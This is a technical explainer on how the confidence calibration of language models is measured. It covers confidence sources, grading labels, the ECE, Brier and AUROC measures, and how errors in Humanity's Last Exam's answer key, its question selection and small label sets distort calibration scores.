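# Checking whether a language model's confidence is calibrated when correct answers are scarce or the model grades itself

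## What calibration means and how it is measured

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. For example, if a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Meteorologists have long checked their forecasts this way, and one of the standard measures, the Brier score, first appeared in *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950. Researchers now apply the same check to large language models. A model's wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones, so readers need some other signal of how far to trust an answer.

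The check takes two inputs for each answer. One is a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 read as the probability that the answer is right. The other is a correctness label, a verdict of right or wrong. A model is calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the answers with confidence p are right:

Pr(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of ten predictions, each with confidence 0.7. The model is calibrated at that confidence level if seven are right, and overconfident if only four are. The definition applies to groups of answers because a single answer is either right or wrong.

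A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, even though 30% of its answers are wrong. A model that always reports 0.99 and is right 90% of the time is more accurate but worse calibrated. The same difference appears in real models. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and found that GPT-4.1 was accurate but poorly calibrated, while Qwen3-235B-A22B was less accurate but reported more reliable confidence.

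Calibration is different from discrimination, which is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A forecaster who says "99%" before every wet day and "90%" before every dry one is badly calibrated but discriminates perfectly, because every wet day gets a higher forecast than any dry day.

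Model developers publish a great deal about accuracy and little about the rest. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical reports for nine recent model families, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. (They offer this as an illustration and not a full survey; OpenAI's older GPT-4 report did include some.)

### Where the confidence score comes from

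A language model has several things one could call its confidence, and they can disagree about the same answer.

The oldest measure of confidence is the token probability. A model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so testers usually take the geometric mean, which for an answer of T tokens is the product raised to the power 1/T. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6.

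Strictly speaking, this is the probability of a particular wording. A model that is sure of the answer might still split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", making neither look very likely. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) raised this problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* and avoided it by using lettered options. When the model only had to choose (A), (B) or (C), the probabilities from their largest models were well calibrated.

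Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four question-answering datasets. They held each answer, its correctness label and the model's stated confidence percentage fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence figure. In 8 of the 20 model-dataset pairings, changing the context reversed whether the token probability or the stated percentage looked better calibrated. A report that token probabilities are better calibrated is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the prompt used to measure them.

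The stated percentage is simpler to get, because the tester only has to ask the model for an answer and the probability that it is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the resulting number depends both on whether the model has any internal sense of its uncertainty and on whether it puts that sense into words accurately. The number also changes with the phrasing of the request. Tao and colleagues instead had a second model read the answer and turn hedging words such as "probably" or "might" into a number. Across their 80 models, this beat both stated percentages and token probabilities on calibration and on ranking. Some of the ranking success was accidental, because small models often failed to follow the instructions and gave garbled replies, which the second model scored as uncertain, and many of these were wrong anyway.

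Agreement among samples needs no introspection from the model. Most models answer with some randomness, so a tester can put the same question ten times and count. If seven of the ten answers match, the confidence is 0.7, in the version that Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, describe. The price is ten full answers for one score. (A close relative is self-consistency, the probability that a fresh answer agrees with the first.)

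Kadavath and colleagues introduced another method, P(True). They showed the model a question and one of its own answers, asked whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability of the word "True" as the score. The score separated right answers from wrong ones across trivia, arithmetic and code. It was well calibrated only when the prompt contained worked examples, and the models tended to overrate the plausibility of their own samples.

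Finally, one can train a predictor, a small classifier fitted to past answers labeled as correct or incorrect. The classifier may read only the text of the question and answer, but often it is a probe, which reads the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. The probes that Yang and colleagues trained used only the question and took less compute than generating a single token. They were generally the best method on two of the three models tested. Unlike the other methods, a trained predictor needs correctness labels before anyone can use it. Checking it then requires more labels, on different answers.

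The methods differ in how much of the model a tester has to see. Probes need the activations, so the tester must run the model or have the cooperation of whoever does. Token probabilities and P(True) need the probabilities of output tokens, which a company can provide while keeping everything else private, though not all do. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* says that models in that family return token probabilities only with reasoning effort set to "none", and that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that setting. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性* says that its interface for calling Claude from software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for token probabilities. Stated percentages, hedging words, agreement among samples and predictors trained on text need only the text that any user receives. Without token probabilities, a tester could still estimate P(True) by asking the true-or-false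 question many times and using the share of "True" replies.

"The probability that the answer is right" can refer to the model's success rate on a question or to the correctness of a particular answer. Suppose a model gets a question right on seven tries out of ten. The ideal confidence is 0.7 before it answers, but 1 or 0 afterward, because the answer it gave is either right or wrong. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to give one confidence estimate before reasoning and another after answering. They scored the first against the model's success rate on the question and the second against whether the answer was correct. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction. Calibration in the usual sense concerns the particular answer.

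### Where the correctness label comes from

A correctness label is easiest to get when a question has one right answer and an answer key records it. Examples include the letter in a multiple-choice test, the final number in a mathematics problem, and whether a computer program passes its test suite. When there is no key, or the answer is several paragraphs long, a human expert can read the answer and judge whether it is correct. A label from a key or an expert is called a gold label because testers treat it as the truth, even though keys contain mistakes and experts disagree.

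Even with an answer key, grading free text requires a rule for deciding whether an answer matches. Rules based on text overlap take little compute, but they can reject correct answers and accept answers they shouldn't. Exact match, the strictest rule, rejects "the FBI" when the key has "Federal Bureau of Investigation", an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026). Kim and Kang used a looser rule by default, which accepts an answer if, after the text is cleaned up, it contains the reference answer or the reference contains it. That rule accepts "Paris or possibly Lyon" when the key has "Paris".

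For this reason Sarfati and colleagues used a judge, a language model that compares the answer with the reference and decides whether they agree. Judges can handle paraphrase and cost little to run. They can also work without a reference, in which case the verdict depends on what the judge learned in training. If the judge is the same model that wrote the answer, its verdict is a self-assessed label. P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True", is a confidence score, but applying a cutoff of 0.5 turns it into a self-assessed label. Comparing the score with that label will show excellent agreement whether or not the answers are correct.

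Two numbers describe how good a judge is, and measuring them requires gold labels. Sensitivity is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. A judge that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Suppose that of 100 answers, 60 are right and 40 are wrong, and a judge accepts 54 of the right ones and rejects 30 of the wrong ones. Its sensitivity is 54/60, or 0.9, and its specificity is 30/40, or 0.75. It agrees with the gold labels on 84 of the 100 answers, but that figure doesn't show the direction of its errors. The judge accepts ten wrong answers and rejects six right ones, so the model's accuracy appears to be 64% when it is 60%.

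### The reliability diagram and the three measures

Since a confidence of exactly 0.83 may occur only once in a test, testers group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

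Sarfati and colleagues drew a reliability diagram for Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to answer questions about future news events, using 3,020 of its answers. For stated confidence below 0.5, the points were close to the diagonal. Above 0.5, accuracy fell well short of confidence. Answers given at 0.75 were right 44% of the time, and answers given at 0.93 were right 70% of the time. A diagram like this shows at which confidence levels the model is miscalibrated, which no single number can do. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) points out that the plain version does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a point based on four answers looks as reliable as one based on four thousand. Sarfati and colleagues reduced this problem by making the size of each marker depend on the count.

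Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin b weighted by its number of answers n(b) out of N in total:

ECE = Σ [n(b) / N] × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here acc(b) is the share of right answers in bin b, and conf(b) is the mean confidence in that bin. The best possible score is zero. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) took the measure from Naeini and colleagues and divided the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with an equal number of answers in each.

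The choice of bins can matter, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. Suppose a model gives five answers at 0.5 confidence, of which four are right, and five at 0.9, of which three are right. In separate bins, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.3 for each group, so ECE is 0.3. In one wide bin, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so ECE is 0. In practice the effect is often smaller. When Kim and Kang swapped one method of estimating ECE for another, the gap between stated and token confidence moved by 0.005 to 0.027, whereas changing the prompt moved it by 0.287, though each of their 20 pairings had at least 734 answers to bin. ECE also has a sampling error, which grows as the number of labeled answers falls.

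The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence score c and the outcome y, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (c − y)²

Lower is better. A wrong answer at 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum, and a right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01. Someone who says 0.5 to everything scores exactly 0.25. The measure has a property that ECE lacks: nobody can expect to improve their score by reporting something other than the true probability. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model states c, the expected penalty is

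q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is smallest when c equals q. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

The leftover term q(1 − q) depends on the questions and the model's ability, and better calibration does not remove it, so a Brier score is hard to interpret on its own. A model that always states 0.95 and is right 95% of the time has a Brier score of about 0.05, while one that always states 0.5 and is right half the time has 0.25, even though both are perfectly calibrated. Confidence methods are therefore best compared on the same set of answers.

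Yang and colleagues removed the term by sampling 100 answers to each question, estimating the success rate q, and scoring the model's confidence against q directly. Lower scores are better. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, the percentages stated by the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 0.47, worse than the 0.31 that uniformly random numbers would have scored. A trained probe on the same model scored 0.03, but these questions are so hard for a small model that any confidence estimate that stays close to zero will do well.

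AUROC, which stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence score, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = Pr(c of right > c of wrong) + ½ × Pr(c of right = c of wrong)

An AUROC of 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and random scores would give 0.5 on average. Counting ties as half matters when the score is a stated percentage, because a model that gives round numbers produces many ties. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting 0.2 from every score leaves it unchanged but may greatly change ECE.

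Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe on the forecasting model's activations and compared the probe's scores with the percentages the model stated. The two ranked the forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. Either would have worked about as well for choosing the least certain tenth of the forecasts to send to a human, but someone betting at the odds the model stated would have lost money.

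### Ten answers

We can compare the three measures using a hypothetical model that gives ten answers, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6. Three answers in each group are correct.

The group with confidence 0.9 has an accuracy of 0.6, which is a gap of 0.3. The group with confidence 0.6 also has an accuracy of 0.6, so its gap is 0. Each group holds half of the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

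For the Brier score, the group at 0.9 contributes 3 × 0.01 for its right answers and 2 × 0.81 for its wrong ones, a total of 1.65. The group at 0.6 contributes 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20. The Brier score is therefore (1.65 + 1.20) / 10 = 0.285.

AUROC compares the confidence of each right answer with that of each wrong one, so six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. In six pairs the right answer has 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6, and in another six the values are reversed. The remaining twelve are ties and count half each, so AUROC is (6 + 6) / 24 = 0.5, which means the model's confidence does not help separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

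Now suppose the model states 0.6 for all ten answers. Six of the ten are right, so ECE is 0. The Brier score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. All 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer are ties, so AUROC is still 0.5. ECE has gone from mediocre to perfect, although the model's confidence is no better than before at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A third model also gets six out of ten answers right. Its stated confidence is 0.8 for five answers, four of which are right, and 0.4 for the other five, two of which are right.

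| Confidence scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five (three right), 0.6 for five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 for all ten (six right) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 for five (four right), 0.4 for five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

ECE is the same for the last two rows, but the Brier score differs. When all the answers in a group share one confidence score, the Brier score is the sum of two weighted averages over the groups, one of (acc − conf)² and one of acc × (1 − acc). The first measures miscalibration and is 0.045 in the top row and zero in the others. The second shrinks when the model sorts its answers into groups that are mostly right and groups that are mostly wrong, and it is 0.24 in the top two rows and 0.20 in the bottom one. A lower Brier score can therefore come from better calibration or better sorting, and the score alone doesn't show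 which.

The trick in the middle row works at any scale. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each and half of all answers right. A scorer that assigned 0.5 to every answer got an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. A second scorer used each question's exact difficulty and ignored the answers. It got an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, which many would take for a good confidence method, although it gave right and wrong answers to the same question identical confidence. A high AUROC over a mixed set of questions may therefore reflect only an ability to tell which questions are hard. Most authors conclude that ECE should be reported with the Brier score and AUROC, which seems sound.

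All of these figures assume that the labels are correct. If a judge wrongly accepts one of the first model's two wrong answers at 0.9 in the ten-answer example, accuracy in that group appears to be 0.8. ECE drops from 0.15 to 0.05, the Brier score drops from 0.285 to 0.205, and AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.62, so the confidence scores seem to carry information about the errors when they carry none. If the judge had instead wrongly rejected one of the right answers at 0.9, ECE would have risen to 0.25. One wrong label among ten thousand would barely change these figures, but gold labels often number in the dozens or hundreds, and a judge that makes one mistake will usually make more, perhaps most often on the answers that sound most confident.

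## Humanity's Last Exam: calibration scored against disputed answers

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard short-answer questions on mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, written by nearly 1,000 experts. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in January 2025. Its public leaderboard lists a calibration error next to most accuracy scores, which developers rarely do in their own reports. Each question comes with an expert's answer, which would normally count as a gold label. But several audits have found that a large share of these answers are wrong or open to dispute, which affects both the accuracy and the calibration error.

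### How the exam scores confidence

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) asks each model for an explanation, a final answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. OpenAI's o3-mini then judges the answer against the answer key and extracts the confidence. If a response contains no confidence, o3-mini records 100%, which can overstate the model's overconfidence. For example, if a model usually states 60% but omits the number from one answer in twenty, its average recorded confidence rises by 2 points.

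The published calibration error is a relative of ECE. The code sorts the answers by confidence, puts about 100 in each bin, and takes the square root of the average squared gap:

calibration error = √( Σ [n(b) / N] × (acc(b) − conf(b))² )

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. Two bins of equal size with gaps of 10 and 50 points have an ECE of 30 points but a root-mean-square error of 36. On the same bins, root-mean-square error is never smaller than ECE or the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy.

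In the first scores, GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right with a calibration error of 89%, so it must have stated around 90% confidence on most of them. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got 8.0% right with an error of 83%. The maintainers' leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, calls this pattern strong evidence of confabulation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that calibration error cannot measure confabulation. A model that states 0% confidence on every answer has a calibration error of 0 if it makes them all up and 100% if they are all right. The objection is correct, though GPT-4o clearly fits neither case.

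Scores have since improved a lot. The highest accuracy on the leaderboard is now 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39%. The next two models are nearly tied on accuracy, at 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* identifies the model with the 51% error as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It also lists GPT-5.4 Pro, with 44.3% accuracy and a 38% error, and Claude Opus 4.7, with 36.2% accuracy and a 47% error. Some newer entries, such as Sonnet 5.5, include accuracy but not calibration error.

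The two models had nearly the same accuracy on the same questions and answer key, so the 31-point difference in calibration error has to come from the confidence they stated. The better calibrated model's average confidence was at most about 67%, while Gemini's could have been as high as 97%. A faulty key distorts a comparison like this less than it distorts either model's calibration error alone.

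### How much of the key is wrong

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, published the best-known audit in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used one of its agents and some independent experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

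The maintainers found fewer errors. Phan and colleagues report that, in audits of two samples of 200 questions, experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of questions, and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25%, close to what FutureHouse found, if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed. Experts who disagree with the key can themselves be mistaken, so none of these percentages is exactly the share of wrong answers. The maintainers also promised HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting.

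For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, language models made eight attempts at solving it, and internal reviewers weighed the evidence. If a question looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and a final reviewer chose between them. The team accepted 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 undecided. More than 668 answers in the original key may be right, because the team required positive evidence before accepting a question, and many revisions changed only the worked solution, which isn't scored.

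One of the errors concerned a patient with complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. The original answer key listed the damage as being in the reticular formation, but the corrected answer is the midbrain. Under the original key, a model that answered "midbrain" with 95% confidence counted as badly overconfident.

The way the maintainers chose questions probably explains the many errors like this. Before any human review, they tested each submission on several frontier models. A short-answer question went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. A question whose answer key is wrong passes easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. If 4% of 70,000 submissions had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up 2,800, or 22%,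 of the 13,000 questions that reached human reviewers.

### What a wrong key does to the calibration gap

Suppose a model states 70% confidence on a group of questions and is right on 50% of them, so it is overconfident by 20 points. Suppose also that 20% of the answer keys are wrong, that these errors are unrelated to whether the model is right, and that the model's answer never matches a wrong key. The grader then accepts only the right answers to questions with correct keys, which make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the total, so the model appears overconfident by 30 points.

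The same reasoning applies inside each confidence bin. If a is the true accuracy in a bin, e the share of wrong keys there, and m the chance that an answer matches a wrong key, then

measured accuracy = (1 − e) × a + e × m

and the measured accuracy is too low by e × (a − m). With m at zero, the error is proportional to the true accuracy, so it is largest in the bins where the model does best. Here is what happens to a perfectly calibrated model when 20% of the keys are wrong:

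| Stated confidence and true accuracy | Measured accuracy | False overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2 points |
| 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| 90% | 72% | 18 points |

If each row holds a third of the answers, the model gets a calibration error of about 12% when it should get zero. In the bottom row, the grader rejects 28% of the answers, but 18 of those 28 percentage points are correct answers to questions with wrong keys. Nearly two-thirds of the model's most confident "mistakes" are therefore correct.

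This also means the problem grows as models improve. If we treat the maintainers' 15.4% as the share of wrong keys and keep the other assumptions, GPT-4o's true accuracy would be 3.2% instead of 2.7%, a small difference next to its calibration error of 89%. The current leader's true accuracy would be 64.8% instead of 54.8%, and those 10 points are a sizeable part of its calibration error of 39%.

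### What happened when the key was corrected

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after their revisions, so we can see how close this arithmetic comes.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, revised | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 45% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 56% | 49% |
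| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 40% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 56% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 73% | 63% |

Calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points, almost exactly as much as accuracy rose. This would happen if the models kept stating the same confidence while the grader accepted more of their answers, and average confidence over the full set did barely change. So wrong answer keys and faulty questions had made the models look worse than they were, but most of the miscalibration remained. The revised set may still contain some label errors because the team kept the 689 undecided questions in its release.

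The effect is much larger on the questions where the team changed the question or the answer. On these, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63% to 28%. That accuracy gain of about 38 points, compared with 10 on the full set, implies that the changed questions make up about 26% of the set. Its accuracy on the other 74% works out to about 40%.

GPT-5.2 therefore did better on the repaired questions than on those that needed no repair, which contradicts the simple arithmetic's assumption that its success was independent of whether the key was wrong. One reason is the selection process, since an easy question could get into the exam only if its key was wrong. Some of the gain may also come from the repair process, which had two features that would favor the models. Language models that had seen earlier model answers proposed some of the corrections, although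 experts made the final decisions. Strong disagreement between the models and a key could also prompt a review, so a wrong key that matched the models' answers was less likely to be noticed.

A model's confidence reveals bad questions only to a small extent. When Zhai and colleagues repaired errors in the wording of questions, average confidence on those questions rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model, so confidence does seem to respond to flawed wording. But a model isn't shown the answer key, so its confidence can't respond to errors in the key.

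### Questions chosen because models failed them

The way the maintainers chose the questions would be a problem even with a perfect answer key. Selecting questions that a model got wrong makes the model look overconfident on them, though it may have been well calibrated across all the questions it was given.

For example, suppose a model states 70% confidence on each of 1,000 questions. It answers 750 of them correctly in 90% of attempts. The other 250 are traps, which seem just as easy to the model but which it gets right only 10% of the time. It should get 675 + 25 = 700 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Now keep only the questions it fails on a first attempt, which are, on average, 75 ordinary questions and 225 traps. If the model tries these 300 again, it still states 70% but should get only 67.5 + 22.5 = 90 right, or 30%, so the selection alone makes it appear overconfident by 40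 points.

For a newer model, the size of the effect depends on how far its mistakes overlap with those of the models used for filtering. The effect is the full 40 points if the newer model makes the same mistakes, and zero if its mistakes are unrelated, in which case it gets about 70% of the 300 questions right. Real models are probably somewhere in between, since they are trained on much of the same text. The rise in top accuracy from under 10% to 54.8% shows that recent models avoid many of the old mistakes, but it doesn't show how much overlap is left. Researchers could test this by running a new model on a sample of the roughly 57,000 submissions that the filter removed and comparing its accuracy there with its accuracy on the exam at the same stated confidence.

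Each new edition may also repeat the selection. Scale Labs reports that the September 17, 2026 version of HLE-Rolling corrected errors and replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a held-out set. If "easy" questions are those that recent models got right, those models will look more overconfident than before.

The maintainers launched another version that month, HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* page listed top accuracies of 60.6%, 55.0% and 53.2%, the last for Gemini 4 Argon, but no calibration errors. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 80.2%. A model with that accuracy can be overconfident by at most 20 points on average, so the much greater overconfidence of 2025 could not recur on this version. Its calibration error could exceed 80% only if it stated far too little confidence.

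### The same question on other tests

Models look much better calibrated on other question sets. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 somewhat older models on six sets and found that stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The gap depended strongly on difficulty. Models were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, where average accuracy was 59%, and almost all were underconfident on easy science and reading questions.

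One of the six sets avoids both of the exam's weaknesses. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Michael and colleagues computed the true probability from US government life tables, so there was no expert's answer to dispute. They made the task harder by narrowing the range, not by picking questions that models had failed. On the hardest version, average confidence was 34% and the true probability of success was 10%. Overconfidence on hard questions is therefore real, and at least some of what Humanity's Last Exam measures would remain if its answer key were perfect and its questions were chosen without regard to whether models failed them.

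*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) avoids an answer key in a different way, by having models fill gaps in equational proofs and checking every step with a program. It still found widespread overconfidence, but ECE was only about 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. On the revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, calibration error was 36% for GPT-5.2 and 46% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the difference arises because the exam's scores use root-mean-square error, which weights large gaps more heavily than ECE does. The rest could come from harder questions, the selection of questions that models fail, or remaining errors in the answer key, and the published scores do not separate these causes.

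## What fifty or five hundred labels can show

Humanity's Last Exam has a long answer key, though a faulty one. Many calibration tests have only a few dozen or a few hundred labels, and a result from so few can be far off even if every label is correct. In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) measured how far off it can be by repeatedly calculating ECE on samples of different sizes.

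They used WinoBias, a set of sentences that each contain two people and a pronoun. In one example, a developer argues with a designer and slaps "him" or "her". Human annotators marked which pronoun fits the stereotype, and the model counts as right if it prefers the same one. These labels record judgments about stereotypes rather than facts, but ECE is calculated the same way. On all 771 sentences, the small open model DeepSeek-8B had an ECE of 0.240. They then drew 100 random subsets at each of five sizes.

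| Labels | Mean ECE | Standard deviation | Standard deviation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| 150 | 0.243 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 | 0.013 |

A tester with one sample of 50 labels could easily have reported an ECE anywhere from 0.19 to 0.34. The results vary very little with 500 labels, partly because Sabir and colleagues drew each subset without replacement from the same 771 sentences. Two subsets of 500 share about 324 sentences, and subsets of 771 would all have given exactly the same ECE. The published spread therefore understates how much ECE would vary between fresh sets of 500 sentences.

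The last column of the table corrects for this. For subsets of 500, it divides the spread by √((771 − 500) / 770), or 0.59. This is the correction for a simple average, which ECE is not quite, but it seems to work well here. The corrected spread falls by a factor of 3.1 between 50 and 500 labels, close to the √10, or 3.2, expected from ten times as many independent labels.

### Why small samples inflate ECE

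The smaller samples also gave a higher ECE on average, because ECE adds up the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy. In a small bin, a calibrated model will by chance get a few more or a few fewer answers right than its confidence implies. Both count as positive gaps, so they never cancel.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 0.8 for five answers. Each answer has an 80% chance of being right, so the binomial distribution gives the probability of every possible result:

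| Right answers out of five | Probability | Gap from 0.8 | Probability × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.2 | 0.066 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.205 | 0.2 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 0.4 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.6 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.8 | 0.0003 |

The last column adds up to 0.131, which is the expected gap in one bin. If a tester has 50 labels in ten bins like this one, ECE is the average of the ten gaps, so its expected value is also about 0.13, even though the true calibration error is zero.

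With fifty labels per bin, the observed accuracy roughly follows a normal distribution around 0.8. Its standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057. The average absolute deviation of a normal distribution is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation, which gives 0.045. So 500 labels in ten bins still produce an ECE of about 0.045 for a model with no calibration error at all. More generally, if N labels fall evenly into B bins and the accuracy in each is about p, a calibrated model has

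expected ECE ≈ 0.8 × √( p(1 − p) × B / N )

Getting this down to 0.01 with ten bins and an accuracy of 0.8 would take about 10,000 labels.

The inflation is smaller when the model is miscalibrated. If the true gap in a bin is large, chance rarely reverses its direction, so errors above and below the true gap mostly cancel. If the true accuracy is 0.65 and the stated confidence is 0.89, similar to DeepSeek-8B's results on WinoBias, the same calculation with five labels per bin gives an expected ECE of 0.266. The true value is 0.24, and the subsets of 50 averaged 0.263.

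Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied the problem in simulations where they knew the true calibration error. They imitated the confidence scores of an image classifier, made the simulated model perfectly calibrated, and drew a million samples of 200 answers. The binned error was well above zero, even though the true error was zero. The inflation was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which is a problem for testers hoping to confirm that a fix has made a model perfectly calibrated. The researchers also used binned error to choose among three methods of correcting the confidence of ten image classifiers. They chose the best method for only three classifiers this way, compared with seven when they used a less biased estimate.

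Inflation can also distort comparisons between models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives the bias for squared gaps and finds that, above 50% accuracy, it shrinks as accuracy rises. For ordinary ECE with fifty labels per bin, the binomial calculation gives an expected value of 0.025 for a perfectly calibrated model that is right 95% of the time and 0.055 for one that is right 60% of the time, so the less accurate model looks about twice as badly calibrated.

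*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) compared different amounts of reasoning on 47 trick questions, which left 40 to 50 usable answers per setting. ECE was 0.044 with no reasoning and 0.050 with a medium amount, where the standard deviation across three runs was 0.049. The paper calls these estimates indicative and says the two settings cannot be told apart. Neither ECE can be told apart from zero either, because a perfectly calibrated model with 45 answers, all in one bin at 0.8 confidence, would have an expected ECE of 0.048.

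Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of answers produce less inflation than bins of equal width. They also proposed using as many such bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) reduces the inflation by splitting the labels into two parts. For ordinary ECE, the first part is used only to determine whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level, and the second is used to measure the gap in that direction. If the model is calibrated, any direction found in the first part is due to chance, so the gap measured on the second part averages zero. However, splitting leaves fewer labels for each step, and a wrong guess about the direction makes the estimate too low.

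### An interval for one bin

A tester with few labels can also estimate a range for the accuracy in one bin instead of computing a single score. The textbook 95% interval is a ± 1.96 × √( a(1 − a) / n ), where a is the observed accuracy and n is the number of labels. This formula fails badly in small samples. If all five answers in a bin are right, the interval has zero width, even though five right answers don't prove that the model is always right.

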